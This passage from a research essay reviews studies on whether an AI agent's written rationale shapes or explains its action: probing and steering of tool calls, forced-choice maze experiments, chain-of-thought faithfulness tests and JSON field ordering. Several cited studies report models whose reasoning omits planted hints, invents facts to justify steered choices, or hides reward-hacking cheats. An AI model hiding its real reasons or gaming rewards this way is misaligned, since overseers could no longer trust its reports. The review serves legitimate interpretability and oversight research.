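Cooperation isn't always the better choice either. In Li and Shirado's repeated game, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. A company negotiating through an agent might want it to act like o1, but the organizer of a shared project would not.

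Results for newer models are inconsistent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared three pairs of models with and without thinking. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result, and thinking made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models that answered directly often failed to make the self-interested choice that game theory predicts. Adding a chain of thought did not consistently change this.

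Many current models cooperate so rarely that reasoning can't reduce their cooperation much. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of the nine models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, almost never cooperated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o. Instructions also matter. *CoopEval* (2026), another test of cooperation, told each model to maximize its own points, while Li and Shirado left the players' aims open.

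Newer reasoning models do cooperate when they have a reason to. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On average, they cooperated about 91% of the time with generous opponents and 18% of the time with exploitative ones.

Reasoning can also make a model cooperate when it shouldn't. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma with flipped payoffs. The model defected in the first round 70% of the time without a reasoning step, but only 35% of the time with one. In its reasoning, it recognized the familiar game and chose to encourage long-run cooperation, as if the usual payoffs still applied. A refund agent could make a similar mistake by recalling how shops usually treat late returns and overlooking its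 own shop's policy.

Small changes elsewhere in the prompt can have even larger effects. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one game, when answering without reasoning first, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one round, 99.3% with three and 0% with five.

### Agents that call tools

No published experiment seems to have swapped the order of the rationale and the tool call in an agent like the refund desk and counted how many of its discretionary decisions change. The closest is the test of the driving model with mixed training in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*. The task in that test had correct answers, but one of the measurements is also relevant to choices that rest on judgement.

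The researchers replaced the camera image with a black frame and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct direction fell. When the model wrote the action first, it fell by 1.85, which made the correct direction about six times less likely, again assuming natural logarithms. When the model wrote the rationale first, it fell by only 0.24, which made the correct direction about 1.3 times less likely. This is probably because the rationale had already described the scene, so the model could use that description instead of the image.

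If refund agents work the same way, a rationale-first agent would rely more on its own summary of the customer's message, and less on the message itself, than an action-first agent would. If that summary mentioned the early fault but left out the missing proof, the agent might be more likely to grant the refund.

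## Whether the choice is settled before the rationale is written

A skeptic could object that the order of the fields doesn't affect the decision, because the model has already chosen its action by the time it starts writing. On this view, an agent that lists its reasons and then refuses the headphone refund would have refused anyway, and putting the rationale first only makes the refusal appear later in the record.

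The objection depends on three claims: that the choice is predictable before the model writes any reasons, that the early signal behind the prediction causes the choice, and that the reasons the model then writes make no difference. Experiments support the first claim on many tasks and give some support to the second. But the action usually changes when researchers replace the written reasoning with different reasoning, which is evidence against the third.

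Most of this research uses fairly small models with public weights, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations. Most of it also studies thinking traces, which tend to be much longer than the text in a rationale field.

### Predicting the action from activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from such a list. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For the decision to call a tool, the formula is

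P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know what the model eventually did, and then test the probe on new examples.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, fitted probes to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether each would call a tool when given requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The earliest probes used activations from just before the first reasoning token. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random request that led to a call higher than a random request that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best early probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95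 in three.

The early prediction agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late probe matched the actual decision almost perfectly. So the early signal was strong, but it differed from the final decision in up to a fifth of cases.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that early predictions of a model's answer are most accurate on tasks where reasoning helps least. They tested five small models without built-in reasoning on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Before the reasoning began, their probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the anachronism questions and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026)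 treats it as established that activations can encode an answer before the reasoning starts.

Early prediction does not always work. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. When the assistant reasoned first, probes could predict its decision only after the reasoning had begun. In a version trained to decide directly, probes could already predict the decision at the prompt.

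Mendi and Bent also warn that a probe can succeed by using clues in the text, without detecting a decision. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model won't call the tool. A probe may detect this mismatch between the request and the tool before the model has used it to decide. Cox and colleagues reach a similar view of their own probes, which seem to detect general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

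### Steering the early signal

To test whether the signal causes the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations directly, a method called steering. They averaged the activations before reasoning for requests that led to a tool call, did the same for requests that did not, and took the difference:

v = average(call) − average(no call).

They then replaced the activations h with h + αv while the model ran. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 test requests for each direction:

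| Model and benchmark | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract says that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, although the lowest rate at the strongest setting is 11%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped. The effect therefore depends on the steering direction, not just on disturbing the model.

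When steering flipped a decision, the model often defended the new one in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 flips from not calling a tool to calling one. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Of the 27 flips in the opposite direction on which the two judges agreed, 18 mainly involved much longer hesitation.

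This resembles post-hoc rationalization, but the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped cause the flip. In one example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called the search tool. With steering, it wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool also needed the name of a state, and then asked the user for more information. The steering may have produced these doubts, which may then have led the model to ask.

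Qwen3-4B's results suggest that its reasoning can affect its decisions. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 18% to 29% of decisions with thinking turned off and 26% to 62% with it on. If the reasoning only justified decisions the model had already made, turning it on should not make them easier to flip. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

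Cox and colleagues found evidence that something other than the written reasons can determine a model's answer. Their steered models sometimes invented a false premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. At other times the models stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, so the reasons can't explain the new answer. But the steering also acted on the answer itself, so it may have changed the final word without changing any earlier decision. Steering rarely changed the answer of the one reasoning model they tested.

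A cleaner experiment would steer the model only before its first reasoning token. If the action still flipped, the early signal would have caused it, either directly or by changing the reasoning. Neither study reports this test.

### Forcing a choice partway through

Another way to find out when a model decides is to interrupt it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote a thinking trace and then chose left, right, up or down.

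The researchers cut each trace at up to 80 points. At each cut they added a fixed ending that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each direction. They did this for 1,276 decisions, with about 98,000 cuts in total. The most probable direction at a cut is the model's preferred action at that point. If âₖ is the preferred action at cut k, commitment is the earliest k for which

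âⱼ = âₖ for every later cut j.

Before any reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.34 to the direction it eventually chose. Guessing among the four directions would give 0.25. This small advantage partly reflects a general preference for going right. When the model went right, that direction had an initial probability of 0.66, but when it went up or down, the chosen direction had an initial probability of only 0.14.

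The average probability of the action the model eventually chose rose to 0.92 over the final quarter of the trace. The pattern was nearly the same at cuts before the model first mentioned a possible move, so it was not simply repeating a direction it had already named. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace. Before committing, the model changed its preferred action six times on average.

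These results partly fit the objection. About half of a typical trace came after the model had committed, meaning its preferred action no longer changed. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could find a clear statement of the final choice, the model committed a median of 523 tokens before that statement. But its preference was weak at the start and often changed before commitment, so the choice was not already settled when the reasoning began.

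We can tell when a model committed to an action only by looking back at its later reasoning. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the model changed its preference later in 8.9% of cases. Stopping the reasoning at that point would sometimes produce a different action. Forcing an answer also interrupts the model in an unusual way, so the result shows what it would do if it had to act immediately, which may not match any internal decision.

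### Giving the model different reasoning

A preference that changes during the reasoning might change for reasons unrelated to the text. Okcu and colleagues tested this by pairing the prompt from decision A with the beginning of the reasoning trace from decision B, which had ended in a different direction, and forcing a choice. The action mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though the prompt showed a different situation. Across 396 such pairs, the direction from B received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the trace they transplanted, while the direction from A received 0.13 to 0.17.

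Transplanting only the first 10% of a trace still had a strong effect. This is surprising, because in the main experiment the eventual action had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning. The paper does not explain the gap, and the selection of pairs may have contributed to it. The result for the longest transplants is easier to interpret. The prompt still had some influence, since the model's top choice matched the transplanted reasoning in 69% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and the reasoning belonged together.

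The researchers also inserted a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The forced choice switched to the suggested move every time when the eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Like the corrupted rationales in the driving experiment, the inserted sentence stated the decision outright, and the model had to answer before it could reconsider. The test therefore shows that a written conclusion can override a strong preference, but it gives less evidence about the effect of the reasons behind a conclusion.

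Changing the activations directly had much less effect here than in the tool-calling study. Okcu and colleagues steered the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a chosen direction and succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they steered in a random direction. Steering throughout the reasoning, as in the tool-calling study, also lets the model write different reasons, which could explain part of the difference. The models, tasks and methods also differed, and other edits to the activations might have worked better.

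Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a closer test of an agent that uses tools. Their agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. During each task, a background process sometimes locked or unlocked a file and announced which file had changed but not its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted directly, and in about 2% when it reasoned first.

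To see whether the action followed the reasoning or the history, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers then swapped the two texts. In the first set of pairs, the file's lock never changed. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when it was locked and 45 when it was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 41 of 104 pairs under both histories. For each model, changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. The history still affected the probability of the move, but usually not enough to change the action.

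The result was less uniform when the lock had switched once since the start. The table shows how many times each model moved the file:

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Written for this history | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

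There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without reasoning, both models tended to act on the outdated lock. Reasoning reversed this for Qwen3-8B, and swapping the reasoning reversed it again. For Qwen3.5-9B, Mouseli and Moayedi report that a swap changed little. Reasoning cut this model's moves of the locked file from 98 to 7, and both versions of the reasoning led to few moves. The small effect of the swap therefore does not show that the model ignored its reasoning.

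In another exception, they edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, and the model's decision about moving the file changed in just one pair. In one edited text, the reasoning listed a file as unlocked but still included a note not to touch it, and the agent didn't move it. The models appear to follow the plan at the end of their reasoning more than the facts that led to it. A refund agent would show the same pattern if "34 days" in its rationale were changed to "24 days", the sentence recommending refusal stayed in, and the agent still refused.

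On a fixed set of histories, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule from 49% to 6%. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with the same number of dots, the share was 47%, so extra computation does not explain the benefit of reasoning in this task. They tested two models from one developer in a small artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real support desk.

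### Predictable does not mean fixed

An outcome can be predictable even if it depends on the steps that lead to it. A teacher may be almost certain that a good student will solve a long division problem correctly, but the student still needs to write out the steps. If someone replaced those steps with errors, the answer would probably change.

Cox and colleagues found this pattern on the anachronism questions. Their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Yet when they gave the models a chain of thought with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis usually had much less effect. Across all tasks, it changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. The models often did not need the reasoning to reach their usual answer, but they would still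 follow reasoning that implied a different one.

Changes to the prompt can have the same effect. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used a simple search rule to predict which solution a model would favor on puzzles with several correct answers. The rule correctly predicted each of the three main models' most frequent answer in about two-thirds of cases. When the prompt listed the possible values in reverse order, many answers moved to the solution the rule predicted for the new order. When extra clues pointed to solutions the models rarely gave, the models could usually find them.

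Being able to predict a model's choice does not show that the choice is fixed, nor does it show that field order has no effect. An order effect is a difference between the action a model takes when it has to act at once and the action it takes after writing its reasons. The tool-calling probes predict the second action, so their success does not show that the first would be the same.

Take the assistant that decides whether to speak. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke at 23% of them, but it also missed many more chances to help. Even if a probe could perfectly predict that 23% before the first reasoning token, removing the reasoning would still change about three-quarters of the decisions at moments when the assistant should have stayed silent.

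Moderate prediction leaves even more room for an effect. In the earlier headphones example, the best prediction before the rationale-first agent writes anything is "grant", which is right 62% of the time. Once the rationale is visible, the best prediction is "grant" after the fault rationale and "refuse" after the deadline rationale, which is right

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%

of the time. The early prediction beats a coin toss, but the rationale still settles much of what the prompt leaves open, and the order effect in that example was 17 points.

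If an agent's action can be predicted almost perfectly before it writes its rationale, differences between its rationales from run to run have little effect on the outcome. Suppose a rationale-first agent grants a particular refund in 99% of runs. If some kind of rationale leads it to refuse at least half the time, the agent can write that kind in at most 2% of runs, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. But such a rationale could still change the action if someone inserted it, and the agent might still decide differently if it had to choose before writing a rationale.

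A probe's average accuracy can also hide poor predictions on borderline requests, where the order of justification and choice is most likely to change the decision. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the agent's decision on all of 90 easy refund requests and on half of 10 borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it does no better than guessing on the borderline requests.

### Early inclination and commitment

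The tool-calling and maze studies measure different things on different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree about when models decide. A model has an early inclination if a probe or a forced choice can detect a lean towards an action at the start. It commits when its preferred action stops changing. A model can have an inclination at the first token, change its preferred action several times and commit much later, possibly to the original action.

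Other studies define the point of commitment differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the point where a model can first give the correct answer from the point after which its answer stays correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first as its commitment point. A model that changes its preference six times in a trace could reach the right answer early, leave it and return to it, so this definition can place commitment much earlier than the maze study's does.

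Forced choices before any reasoning come closest to comparing D with F. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports how often the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end. The models included several from the Qwen3 family and gpt-oss-20b:

| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a set | 87–99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
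| Problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

If reasoning never changes the answer, acting at once gives the same result as reasoning first. For Qwen3-4B, the answer stayed the same for 97.7% of tool choices, so reasoning changed at most 2.3% of them. On numeric problems it stayed the same only 19.4% of the time, so order could matter much more there. The objection is therefore nearly right about tool choices but badly wrong about numeric problems. A request often makes the right tool obvious, but the next step in a maze or the current state of a lock takes some working out.

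How early the choice is settled depends on the model as well as the task. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, placed commitment at the sentence that most increased the model's confidence. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude questions the models could already answer correctly without reasoning, so they don't measure how often the choice is settled from the start.

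Scalena and colleagues also found that reasoning had less influence after the commitment point, though heavily corrupting it could still change the answer. They changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they made the changes before the commitment point and removed the text after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed only the later text, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the rates fell to 27% and 72%.

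These results help explain why swapping the fields should matter less for a reasoning model. The model will often choose its action in the thinking trace, before it writes either field. In the maze study, the forced choice at the last cut matched the final action in all 1,276 decisions. A rationale written after such a trace would usually have little effect on the action, unless it contradicted the conclusion the model had already reached.

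## Whether the rationale gives the real reasons

Evidence that a written rationale influences an action doesn't show that the rationale explains the action correctly. It can determine the action and still leave out what led to it. A rationale can also be correct even if it has almost no effect on the action. This distinction matters to an auditor who reads the refund desk's records, because the auditor needs correct explanations.

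### Two kinds of faithfulness

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two properties that researchers often call simply "faithfulness". A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it names the factors that determined the action, and causal faithfulness if the action depends on the rationale's content. A rationale can have explanatory faithfulness whether it comes before or after the action, but it can have causal faithfulness only if it comes before.

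If the action-first agent grants the headphone refund because of the early fault and then gives that as its reason, its rationale has explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness.

The opposite can happen in the rationale-first record. In the earlier example, the agent dwelt on the fault with probability 0.6 and on the missed deadline with probability 0.4, and granted 62% of refunds overall. Now suppose the customer threatens to post a bad review. The threat raises the probability of the fault rationale to 0.9 and has no other effect. The refund rate becomes

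0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

The threat adds 21 percentage points to the refund rate, yet neither rationale mentions it. The rationale also has strong causal faithfulness, because the refund rate is 90% after one version and 20% after the other. A developer who edited the rationale and saw the action change could easily conclude that the rationale includes every reason for the action. The developer would have to remove the threat from the customer's message to find its influence.

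### Networks trained to explain first

Researchers were comparing the two orders several years before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One design predicted the label and then wrote an explanation for it. In the other, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone.

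When the model explained before choosing a label, accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.59% or 81.71%, depending on the version. The share of correct explanations in a hand-checked sample rose from 35% to 50% in one version and 64% in the other. But the designs differed in more than order, because the researchers tuned the label-first design for accurate labels and the explanation-first designs for good explanations.

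Camburu and colleagues argue that explaining first gives more reason to trust that a correct label rests on the right reasons. The design guarantees causal faithfulness, because the second network sees only the explanation, but it doesn't guarantee explanatory faithfulness. A telltale word could tilt the first network towards "contradiction", and the network could then write an explanation to fit. Another of their tests suggests that this was hard for networks of that kind. A network that saw only the second sentence in each pair got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on such shortcuts, but a similar network wrote only about 7 correct explanations. Current language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a good explanation is now weaker evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

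A rationale-first agent doesn't have the 2018 guarantee either. The customer's whole message is still in its input when it writes the action, so it can act on the message and ignore the rationale.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 and asked the models to reason step by step before answering. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 points.

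One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, the model reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and said it was plausible. When the cue favored "implausible", the model reasoned that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and chose that answer. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that followed a cue, only one mentioned the cue. As in the case of the threatening customer, the reasoning came first and led to the answer, but something the reasoning left out had shaped it.

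Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested causal faithfulness instead. They cut a model's reasoning short at various points, forced an answer and compared it with the original. Averaged over the cut points, this changed 44% of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 2% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed 52% of answers on AQuA and 7% on ARC Easy. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, so extra computation alone does not explain the gains where reasoning did help.

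So an answer may not depend on the reasoning written before it. But the ARC Easy result doesn't show that the reasoning is false. A model that can already answer a question about why a metal spoon gets hot can write a correct explanation without relying on it to choose the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting an artificial cue. They asked thousands of pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", several times each. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a reasoned argument each time, sometimes changing the facts they cited to fit. The models did not mention any general leaning towards yes or no in these arguments. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. Stronger models had much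 lower rates: 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on.

The low rates are encouraging, but the test detects a false rationale only when it leads to a contradiction. A model that can correctly identify the bigger of two things will answer consistently whatever reasons it gives.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) also used planted cues, but with reasoning models. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in metadata and a note saying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's thinking trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

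Claude's traces averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left the hint out and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments that each contained a planted way to cheat for reward. The model learned to use the cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the cheat less than 2% of the time.

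All four studies examined reasoning that came before the answer. Together they are strong evidence that putting a rationale first doesn't make it a full account of the choice. They don't show whether the same models would have explained their choices better or worse afterwards, and neither do the steering experiments, in which models defended choices that researchers had pushed them towards.

### Current models

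Tests with planted cues are becoming less useful, because they can score a model only when it follows the cue, and newer models do so less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a model's explanation makes its behaviour in a similar case easier to predict. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation.

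Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested. For GPT-5.2, they raised the share of correct predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Across the models, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. For the two models where the researchers checked, most of the remaining errors did not come from randomness in the models' answers.

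The explanations were much less useful for moral choices, giving only 6% of the possible improvement on trolley problems compared with 43% on diabetes cases. In one trolley problem, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each version ran only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same problem. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its estimate when those details changed.

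All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 7.7% of GPT-5.2's cases and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That label may be too harsh for some of the explanations, because the definition can include cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

An explanation that helps predict a model's decisions might also be a good guess rather than a report of its reasons. To check, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Predictions got slightly worse in every family, which they take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitute explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the original benefit. A refund agent's rationale could therefore help an auditor predict its next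 decision mainly because the agent weighs requests as most models do. The rationale would then help least where the agent has an unusual habit, which is what the auditor most needs to find.

### The same model in both orders

None of this evidence directly compares rationales given before a choice with rationales given after it. A direct comparison would require asking one model the same questions both ways and scoring its explanations in each case.

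Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 75 models and three sets of common-sense questions. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, then recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Explaining before answering typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. They suggest the models could answer these questions without reasoning first. If so, the result may not hold for harder decisions.

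Three smaller comparisons give figures for both orders. Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of insertion on Llama 2 models. Their score is the correlation between how far an inserted word shifted the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so 0 means that mentions give no indication of a word's effect. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people, or GPT-4 in their place, correctly inferred a model's answers to related questions from its explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how much an explanation improved such predictions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3.

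| Model and task | Measure | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, comparing two sentences | Correlation | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| Llama 2 70B, common-sense multiple choice | Correlation | 0.038 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B, spotting the absurd sentence | Correlation | 0.238 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5, factual questions | Correct predictions | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4, factual questions | Correct predictions | 81.1% | 83.9% |
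| GPT-3.5, choosing the better reply | Correct predictions | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, choosing the better reply | Correct predictions | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Three models, weaker predictor | Gain in accuracy | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Three models, stronger predictor | Gain in accuracy | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

Neither order consistently gives better explanations. The largest gap was on the task from the 2018 study, comparing two sentences, and it favored answering first. Llama 2 was also more accurate on that task when it answered first, at 85.5% against 74.9%. Better models tend to give more faithful explanations, so the higher accuracy may account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected reasons written first to be more precise and were surprised to find no clear difference.

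These four studies are thin evidence for a general conclusion. All of them use short questions with a few possible answers, and none involves an agent that calls tools. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier. Hong and Roth used different prompts for the two orders, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The insertion tests check only whether a single word appears in the explanation, so they miss synonyms. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially, so the choice of score also matters.

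The correlation between moral reasons and choices was stronger when models reasoned first, but it was calculated across whole models rather than individual decisions. Mayne and colleagues come closest to having the data to test this for current models, because they randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. However, their main results combine the two orders.

### Whether a later rationale is worthless

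Placing a rationale after the action might make it unfaithful, even if no position makes it faithful. On this view, such a rationale is only a story about the action, and an auditor should discard it.

One example shows that this is too strong. In the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B had to say which of two sentences violates common sense, and then explain its answer. It correctly rejected "Japan is the main currency used in Yen". The researchers then added a word to the other sentence, so that it said yen is the main currency "silently used in Japan". The model rejected that sentence instead, and explained that currency is not used silently. Although the model wrote this explanation after answering, it named the word that had changed the answer.

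The same model, also answering first, had to choose between a sentence about summers always being rainy and one about summers always being cold. Changing "summers" to "tragic summers" in the first sentence made it switch to the second. It explained that summers are warm, not cold, which is true but leaves out the word "tragic", which had caused the switch. A reader couldn't tell from the position or style of the two explanations which one to believe.

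The averages also suggest that explanations written after the answer had some value. Gemma 3 27B has no thinking trace, so when it answered first in the study by Mayne and colleagues, it had not yet written any reasoning. Its explanations produced an average of 35% of the possible improvement across both orders. If those written after the answer had produced none, those written before it would have had to produce about 70%, nearly twice the average of the best model in the study.

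A later rationale deserves much less trust when a model is made to justify an answer it did not choose. Chen and colleagues did this with questions that a model had answered correctly. People's predictions were right 83.4% of the time when based on the model's normal explanations but 38.2% of the time when based on the forced ones, which is worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions.

An action-first agent can end up in a similar position without anyone forcing it. Suppose it grants a certain kind of refund 95% of the time, but on one run the random draw produces "refuse". It will probably then write a confident paragraph about the deadline. A reader of that paragraph would expect the agent to refuse the next request of this kind, when it would probably grant it.

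In the earlier example of a borderline request, the action-first agent grants the headphone refund 45% of the time. The customer's message is the same on every run, so nothing in it can explain why the agent grants the refund on one run and refuses it on another. The agent could honestly explain its decision only by describing it as close to arbitrary. For one trolley problem, GPT-5.2 did write that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose.

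When the agent writes its rationale first, much of the randomness enters before it chooses an action. Random sampling determines whether the rationale focuses on the fault or the deadline, and the action usually follows from that. The rationale then shows part of why this run differed from the last one, though not why that consideration came up. This would be a real advantage of writing the reasons first, but the comparisons above were poorly suited to detecting it. In the largest one, the models always took the most probable token, so there was no random sampling.

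## Field order in agent software

A developer who wants the reasons first has to check that the model writes them first, because the order can change between the developer's code and the model's output. The developer usually defines the record as a class with named fields. A software library turns the class into a schema and sends it to the model's provider. The provider converts the schema into rules for constrained decoding, and the model writes the record under those rules. The scaffold then typically parses the text into an object of the original class, which puts the fields back in the developer's order. So the rationale can appear above the action in a log even if the model wrote the action first.

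### Alphabetical order in Gemini

Castillo blamed Google's Python library for putting "answer" before "reasoning". The programmer in *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema* pointed out that the library stored the fields in a map, a data structure that may not keep its entries in order. But a user in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* quoted Google's documentation as saying that the API itself sorted fields alphabetically by default.

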